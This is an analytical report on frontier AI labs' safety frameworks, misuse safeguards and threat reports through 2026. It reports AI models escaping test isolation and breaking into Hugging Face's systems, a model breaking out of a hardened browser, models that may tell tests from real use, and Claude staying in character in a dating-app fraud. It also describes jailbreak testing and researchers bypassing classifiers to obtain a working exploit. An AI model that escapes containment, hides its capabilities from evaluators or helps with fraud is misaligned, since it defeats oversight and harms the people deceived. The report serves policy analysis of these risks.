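# Do the leading AI companies share a priority on misuse by powerful actors, and does self-interest make them careful?

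## The two claims and the kinds of misuse they cover

Frontier labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Two claims about them come up often in arguments over AI regulation. The shared-priority claim is that all of these companies recognise the danger of AI in the wrong hands and give it priority. The self-interest claim is that they will be careful whatever their values, because a catastrophe would destroy their business. Both claims concern misuse, which is deliberate harm that people do with an AI system. A system acting against its developer's intentions is a separate danger. Company leaders tend to discuss the two dangers together, but an argument that works for one can fail for the other.

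### The claims in the companies' own words

Both claims appeared in unusually plain form in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and the heads of the other companies had to take a position.

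Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, came closest to speaking for the whole industry. Martin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* that Altman told a conference in San Francisco that the public could rely on AI companies to behave well simply "because it's the right thing". He added that companies would "slow down or stop" if they could not keep safety well ahead of capabilities.

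That promise does not mention misuse, but there is other support for the shared-priority claim. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said publicly in August that the biggest risk is one entity with too much control. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review advised by over 30 countries and international organisations, found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections each one triggers. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological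 weapons. A defender of the claim can fairly point out that these companies are rivals that disagree about much else.

Zuckerberg stated the self-interest claim most clearly. In a post that Martin quotes, he wrote that labs "face significant liability if their models cause harm" and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. He also argued in the post that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, as reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) puts the claim more bluntly. A company whose product caused $5 trillion of damage would be out of business, so it has a reason to prevent that, though Baker thinks the reason is too weak. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a more hopeful version, in which recruits choose the company with the better safety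 practices and rivals notice and copy those practices. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but grants that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real".

Not all of these mechanisms apply to misuse. The customer argument mostly doesn't, because a customer who wants an agent that faithfully carries out instructions may be planning a fraud, and an agent perfectly aligned with that customer is a better tool for it. Liability and fear of ruin do apply, at least when the damage is large and someone can trace it to the model. The need for a good reputation among recruits encourages companies to be careful about whatever issues those recruits care about.

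### Which companies

The companies at issue are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, xAI (Grok), Microsoft, and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. In December 2026 the strongest models on sale to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, xAI and Microsoft also train their own models but are not in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market flotation on the way.

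The Chinese developers are some months behind, and they release many of their models with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission. Meta also said in August that it would resume releasing some models this way.

Nvidia is not on the list, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been one of the most outspoken people in this argument. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so it profits from a fast race whichever company wins.

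All the statements above come from American executives. A claim about "all" the leading companies must also hold for xAI and for the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, which is a harder standard than its defenders usually have in mind.

### Why the answer matters for regulation

If both claims hold, governments can mostly stay out, as Huang concludes. He said, "The market forces are already there, we don't need any new laws" (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). On this view, a company should pause if it loses confidence in a product and otherwise move as fast as it can.

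Suppose instead that the companies do care about misuse but have no self-interested reason to act on it. OpenAI described this problem in a summary of research on cooperation between developers. Each company might prefer to release only safe systems, but many believe they can't because a competitor might reach the market first. (Whether fear of disaster can change this is a question for the economic models of racing firms.) In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose the restraint that labs cannot safely adopt alone. In this case, the companies need help coordinating. Amodei wants the US government to issue a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs can agree on safety standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, calls the plan "a cartel by any other name". His suspicion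 has some basis, since a general slowdown would suit whichever company is ahead.

In the reverse case, self-interest makes the companies careful, but they share no concern beyond it. They would then guard against dangers that threaten them and neglect the rest, and regulators would need to work out which dangers the companies were neglecting.

If neither claim holds, only outside rules with penalties will work. Karpf comes close to this view. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and that the proposed remedy lacks enforcement. Amodei has offered outside assessors lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic and cites bank supervision as a precedent. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

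### Whose hands are the wrong hands

Bengio and colleagues sort malicious use by the kind of harm into criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. For judging companies, it is more useful to sort malicious use by which of four groups of people does the harm, because a company has a different relationship with each group.

- Criminals and terrorists. They already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, and the worst fear is a novice with a biological weapon.
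- Hostile states. Security analyses by AI companies, which Bengio and colleagues cite, indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. States are also the most capable thieves of model weights.
- The developers' home governments. A 2023 paper by a group of scientists, which Common Dreams quoted, warned that AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" could bring automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance. A company's own government is an obvious candidate.
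- The companies' own leaders and staff, who have the most capable models before anyone else does and can run them without the restrictions that customers face.

The labels depend on where a company is based. For example, the Chinese government is a hostile state for Anthropic but the home government for Moonshot. A "powerful actor" is a government, military, company leader or well-funded group able to use AI at large scale. Such actors can belong to any of the four groups, but they are mostly in the last three.

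A company can take misuse by one group very seriously and ignore misuse by another, partly because each requires different protections. Safeguards such as refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring constrain customers. They do little to constrain the employees who operate them, or a government that negotiates a version of the model without them.

Protection against one group can also increase the danger from another. Zuckerberg says he fears one entity having too much control. Releasing model weights is a natural response because it spreads power, but some of that power goes to criminals and hostile states, and no developer can monitor what they do with a downloaded copy. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta promises personal agents whose contents only the user can access. That would protect users from Meta's staff and probably from governments, but it would also seem to prevent Meta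 from detecting a user who is planning a crime. Conversely, if a company restricts a dangerous model to a short list of vetted partners, fewer criminals get it, but the company and its partners gain an advantage over everyone else.

Concern about hostile states has a similar effect. Amodei argues that not building AI might put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Someone who accepts this has a reason to build quickly and supply democratic governments with the result, and so a reason to worry less about what those governments do with it. These positions are consistent, but all nine companies can take misuse seriously while each worries about different kinds of it and several neglect the same kinds.

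### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. For example, a household that heats with damp wood because it is cheap saves money, but its neighbours breathe the smoke. The household need not be malicious or ignorant to burn more damp wood than it would if it had to pay for the smoke. Lemieux (2021) traces the idea of externalities to the British economist Arthur Pigou and gives pollution as today's main example.

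The same reasoning applies to people who sincerely fear AI. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), describes a developer deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model threatens humanity, and values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as a career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career. The developer would lose more than that by calling off the project, and so goes ahead. The case for holding back is weaker still if the developer expects a rival to deploy a similar model anyway. A developer can therefore sincerely recognise a danger without giving it priority.

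Who is harmed by a misuse therefore matters a great deal to a company, and this varies across the four groups.

Self-interest ought to work best against theft of weights, which hurts the company directly because the weights are among its most valuable property. Yet participants in discussions that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised in January thought that many labs still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. This is an impression from a set of panels, not a measurement, but it is discouraging for the self-interest claim.

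The harm from ordinary crime committed with AI falls mostly on people other than the developer. If a gang uses a chatbot to write ten thousand fraudulent emails, the victims lose their savings, while the developer may lose some reputation if anyone finds out which model the gang used. A catastrophe would harm the company along with everyone else, so fear of ruin is a real motive to be careful. But a company can lose no more than it has, and the damage to others could be many times larger.

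A company's incentive to prevent misuse can reverse when its home government is the one misusing AI. A government that wants AI for surveillance is a paying customer, while the harm falls on the people it watches. The imbalance is greater when a company's own leaders misuse AI, because the people who would have to prevent the misuse would also gain from it. In both cases, self-interest gives the company very little reason to be careful, apart from the risk of scandal.

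### Words, rules and sacrifices

A company can show that it cares about a danger at three levels: by saying the danger exists, by writing rules about it, and by giving up money or speed because of it. Only the third shows that the danger is a priority, because a priority is something ranked above other things, and that ranking becomes visible only when they conflict.

AI leaders have made many public statements about the technology's risks, some of them years old. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei now writes that slowing down made little sense then,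 and gives a serious reason, which is that the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Still, anyone who relied on the 2023 signatures to forecast behaviour would not have predicted the race that followed.

Written rules are better evidence. They take work, and outsiders can hold a company to them. But most of these commitments are voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a company can rewrite its own rules. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this complaint about Anthropic, which many people regard as the most careful of the labs ("Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent").

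Sacrifices are rarer and need careful interpretation. Zuckerberg says that Meta delayed Muse, an AI agent, over safety and security concerns because it was right "for people and for us". The words "for us" suggest self-interest, and any sensible manufacturer holds back a product that might embarrass it, so the delay supports the self-interest claim more than it shows a priority on misuse. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. If the details confirm this, it is the right kind of evidence for such a priority, though Amodei has the most reason to offer it.

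Stock market plans are not a very good test of how seriously a company takes misuse. Karpf criticizes Amodei because his concern was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's flotation, while Ingham reports that Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own until 2027. Postponing a flotation delays money for shareholders, but it does not by itself slow the training of models or keep criminals from using them.

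The public also won't see some real sacrifices, such as when a lab quietly shelves a dangerous product and loses the income. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many details of safety and security are legitimately confidential, and proposes rigorous checks by third parties with deep access to non-public information. Until such checks are routine, a company's silence about sacrifices is only weak evidence that it has made none.

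## What the companies' written rules and leaders say about misuse

A frontier lab's safety framework is its most detailed public account of the misuse it worries about. Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company sets a threshold for each dangerous capability, and a model that crosses one in tests needs extra protections. Someone inside the company then decides whether those protections are good enough to go ahead. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model reached the top level of the company's scale for the first time, so OpenAI's framework is a good example to examine.

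### One cyber threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. A risk must meet five conditions to be listed. It must be plausible, measurable and severe. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also involve something people could not do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to prevent once set in motion.

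Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for useful security flaws. It is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

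Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model needs strong security, and it needs safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate protections. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified those protections when it published the framework in April 2025.

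On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a then unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

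This was a fairly clear case, because a working attack is hard to dispute. Tests are less reliable when a model performs poorly on them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

OpenAI then had to show that its protections were sufficient. It trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that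 the company's new monitoring of models in training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The company also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause was mainly a response to models exceeding their instructions, so it is weak evidence that the company prioritizes preventing misuse.

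In the last step, a group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI did not fully carry out the promised halt. It delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted a large training run on 28 August. It then announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, written for regulators, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. By that practice, the halt should arguably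 have begun on 7 August.

A defender could answer that the framework worked, since OpenAI held back a valuable product for weeks and spent heavily on protections. I think both readings are fair, but the episode shows how much depends on when a company decides a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

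### The person the rules have in mind

The companies' thresholds for biological weapons closely agree on who the misuser is. OpenAI's High threshold concerns a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, describes people with something like an undergraduate science degree.

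METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that the other companies use similar wording. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and in December 2025 it compared the frameworks of 12 companies. Microsoft's "High" level includes a medium-skilled person with a science education. Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources, and Meta refers to small cells with low or moderate skill. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft also cover experts or well-funded teams who want to develop something new.

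The companies also have to choose a baseline for judging how much a model helps with misuse. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. If the baseline were other current chatbots, each company could justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

METR checked the companies' frameworks for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. It found all nine in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and six in xAI's. The three it did not find in xAI's were conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a testing schedule.

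A vague promise counts as much as a firm one in this checklist, which also dates quickly. METR listed cyber operations among the threats in Anthropic's policy, but the July 2026 version has no threshold at which a model's hacking skill triggers extra protections. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern sabotage by AI systems and AI that automates research. At OpenAI, hacking skill triggered the strictest rule. Anthropic may still have strong cyber safeguards, since it notes that its usage policy deals with other dangers.

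None of METR's 12 frameworks came from Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Twenty companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and include a promise to publish such a framework. That means at least eight signatories had not published one by December 2025. A developer without a framework may still filter its training data or block harmful requests, but outsiders have no published threshold to hold it to.

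The table below sorts the rules by the four groups of misusers. A group counts as covered only if the company names a threat or threshold that fits it. All six American companies also promise to secure their model weights, which should stop some foreign spies and dishonest employees even where the table shows no specific threat. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based on METR's comparison.

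| Company | Criminals and terrorists | Hostile states | Home government | Own leaders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons | State-backed users and thieves, mainly in recommendations for the whole industry | Not named | Insiders up to the chief executive, mainly in recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | No separate threshold | None | None |
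| Google DeepMind (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | No separate threshold | None | None |
| Meta (2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Groups with "extensive resources", which could include states | None | None |
| Microsoft (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks | No separate threshold | None | None |
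| xAI (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks | No separate threshold | None | None |
| Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No framework in METR's comparison | No framework | No framework | No framework |

### Governments and insiders

No company in the table has a threshold for a government using AI to entrench itself or a company leader using AI to seize power. Anthropic comes closest. Its policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

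Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, and no malicious insider will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic notes that internal tools can be less restricted than products, and recommends controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO".

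Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest. The company will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. It will also fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

Even the recommendations leave a good deal out. They apply only once models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or once AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Company leaders have privileged access to powerful models well before then. Anthropic also reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A government's use of Claude to spy on its own citizens would probably not meet that definition.

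Anthropic's current security standard, ASL-3, is even narrower, because in May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it must defend against. It reasoned that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That reasoning is sensible if the worry is bioterrorism, but it does not address an insider who wants the model for some other purpose.

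The people who make the decisions also have a conflict of interest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final judgment on whether the company has assessed its risks adequately. The chief executive therefore helps decide when rules that should constrain the chief executive apply. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive each risk report, at least 200 employees see it without redactions, and staff can report breaches anonymously. These checks would make it harder for a leader to misuse a model quietly, but none gives an outsider the power to stop it.

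OpenAI's five conditions help explain why this kind of misuse is missing from its list. Surveillance builds up gradually, and governments could already do a lot of it in 2021, so it would probably fail two of the conditions. A coup is faster and harder to reverse, but it is much harder to test whether a model could help with one than whether it can break into a browser.

OpenAI used the conditions to drop persuasion, which it had tracked in the first version of its framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Google DeepMind evidently disagrees with OpenAI too, since its framework includes harmful manipulation.

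### What the leaders put first

The leaders' statements match their companies' rules only loosely. In August 2026, Zuckerberg ranked concentrated power as the biggest risk, but the Meta framework that METR examined covers only cyber, chemical and biological threats. Amodei's September 2026 essay names both cyberattacks and bioterrorism, but Anthropic has thresholds only for bioterrorism. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) puts "Democratization" first among its five principles, but none of the capabilities it tracks corresponds to that principle.

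Given these mismatches, a leader's speech is a poor guide to what would make the company delay a model. The leaders may still be sincere, because frameworks deal with dangers that a company can test a model for, and the company may handle others through usage rules or lobbying.

It is harder to tell how the leaders rank misuse against loss of control. Altman promised in September 2026 to slow down if safety fell behind, but he did not distinguish between the two. OpenAI's posts from that summer treat both as serious. *Path to Astra* requires protection against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, while the August post on pacing is mostly about the second.

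When OpenAI does focus on bad actors, its main remedy is to help defenders move faster. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI gives defenders a temporary advantage, which labs and governments should use to fix security flaws before attackers can exploit them. This may well be right, but the remedy also suits a company that sells AI, because it calls for more use of the product.

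Anthropic is the most explicit about falling behind rivals. Its policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when it has strong evidence that all such competitors have good safety measures and it needs to match them. It adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. (Anthropic's earlier policy was less conditional, and the change is part of the companies' record under competition.)

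*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists the protections that Anthropic promises regardless of what competitors do. They include classifiers (automated filters that detect harmful requests), access controls and security controls at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. On paper, Anthropic ranks stopping would-be bioterrorists above keeping up with rivals. It does not give the same priority to the full protections it recommends against leading states and its own insiders.

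### Frameworks that the law requires

Companies used to publish these documents voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe any thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

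A document that the law requires is weaker evidence of a company's priorities than one it publishes voluntarily. The early frameworks are still some evidence, because companies began publishing them in September 2023, before either set of rules existed. For later frameworks, it is more useful to compare what a company chose to cover with what regulators required.

OpenAI has separate documents for its legal obligations and its voluntary rules, so the two can be compared. It published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, while OpenAI (2026) described the voluntary *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers manipulation, including election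 interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not track.

That addition has had little practical effect so far. The law has made OpenAI write about manipulation, a kind of misuse that matters for political power, but OpenAI has not yet set any risk levels for it, so there is no threshold that could delay a model. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

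Anthropic also keeps its own policy separate from the documents it writes for regulators. The California law requires developers to comply with the framework they publish under it, so a company has a reason to put promises it can easily keep in that framework and leave its more ambitious ones in a voluntary document that it can revise when it likes.

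## How the companies try to keep criminals and hostile states from using or stealing their models

Criminals and hostile states can use a powerful model through the product a company sells, or they can take the model itself by stealing its weights or training a copy on its answers. Preventing theft is in the company's own interest because the model is its property, but shutting out bad customers usually means losing some good ones too.

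### Controls on people who use the product

Most companies protect their products in layers. They train the model to refuse requests for help with things like malware or nerve agents, and they use separate classifiers to check requests and answers and block any they flag.

Both layers judge a request mainly by its content, so they work badly when the content looks innocent. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented people talked to at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and nothing inside a conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic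 sampled, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning, including when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

To catch misuse that isn't obvious from a single request, a company has to look at whole accounts. It can refuse service in some countries, ask for proof of identity, store conversations and search them for patterns, and ban abusive accounts. For example, Anthropic banned a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who was using Claude to buy European-made goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. A request for a price quote or a list of suppliers looks mundane, but elsewhere in the account the manager had Claude write briefings that described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls.

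Bans often don't last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

The strictest safeguard is restricted release, in which the company gives a capability only to customers it has vetted. Each customer has to show a legitimate need, so the company doesn't have to spot the bad customers among millions, as it does with a general release.

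### One model sold as two products

Anthropic combines all of these layers in its most capable model. In April 2026 it gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. In June it released the next version in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the current pair, released in November, are still the same underlying model.

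When a customer sends Fable a request, classifiers check whether it concerns a dangerous area of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If they flag it, a weaker model usually answers instead, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* identifies as Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Fable answers all other requests with its full capabilities. Security teams and life sciences researchers whose work suffers can apply to a verification program for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same two groups as eligible to apply for advanced capabilities.

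When Anthropic's filters flag a request, a weaker model answers it. A customer whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so Anthropic can set the filters to flag a broader range of requests. At the June launch, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Outsiders tested the filters before that launch. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, a bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of harmful request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

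Within days, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, supply a working attack. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to comply, according to its statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

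The government lifted the order on 30 June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic admitted that they also flag harmless coding requests more often. It maintained that the Amazon method had not exposed any hacking skills unique to its top models, so the company might not have accepted more false alarms without government pressure.

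Anthropic chose its biology restrictions itself, so they are better evidence of what it cares about. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone build a biological weapon. In August it cut the number of biology questions redirected to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable answer questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable is not usable for professional biology or drug development.

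Anthropic therefore gave up part of a market that it describes as AI's greatest opportunity to do good. This was a real sacrifice, but the smallest one available, because blocking one subject let the company start selling everything else. Anthropic admits that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until the filters improved.

OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, so at least two of the three leading companies have restricted a valuable product because of misuse.

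### What the companies' threat reports show

AI companies can observe misuse that almost nobody else can, and some publish part of what they find. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024 and found that most were using AI to speed up old methods.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude for most of the hands-on work. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used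 AI to build attack tools such as malware.

The September 2026 report covers the nine months from December 2025. Its cyber cases include all of these:

- A Russian espionage group went after more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine and its military drones. It used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
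- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated searches for unknown software flaws turned up more than a dozen candidates in a month.
- A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. That seems right, and it weakens an assumption in the companies' frameworks, which mostly sort attackers by skill and resources.

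The biological cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic describes five research efforts that could support weapons development, but does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. In one, its classifiers blocked requests for help with research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. In another, they limited a researcher working on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models. But two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts designing new molecules that could be either drugs or poisons. Anthropic now believes it can safely offer its best biology capabilities only to vetted users.

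David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, writes in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that it is encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts and used them to improve its defences. But a company can only report the misuse it detects, so a list of disrupted operations is little help in estimating how many others succeeded. In several of these cases, the attackers had stolen the data before Anthropic banned them.

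Anthropic also found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Fable was on general sale for only about two of the nine months and criminals have little reason to choose the most heavily guarded model.

Attackers did switch to other models. The platform for virologists began using a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's top model, whose safeguards its staff judged weaker. One company's safeguards therefore protect the public only as well as those of the least protected model that can do the job.

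Government figures are a useful check because they don't depend on what one company notices. In the spring of 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that this rate had been fairly steady since the previous October, but that most of the incidents now came from hostile governments. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models.

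The NCSC's two statements measure different things, so they don't give a growth rate. The November statement suggests that the companies' controls are pushing many attackers towards open-weight models and black-market accounts without stopping them. The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. For now, a victim's own precautions probably matter more than any AI company's.

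### Why open weights remove most of these protections

Classifiers, identity checks, monitoring and bans all run on the developer's computers, so someone who downloads a model and runs it elsewhere avoids them. The trained-in refusals come with the weights, but a downloader can retrain the model to weaken them. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable in under three weeks, but once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall or repair the copies other people have.

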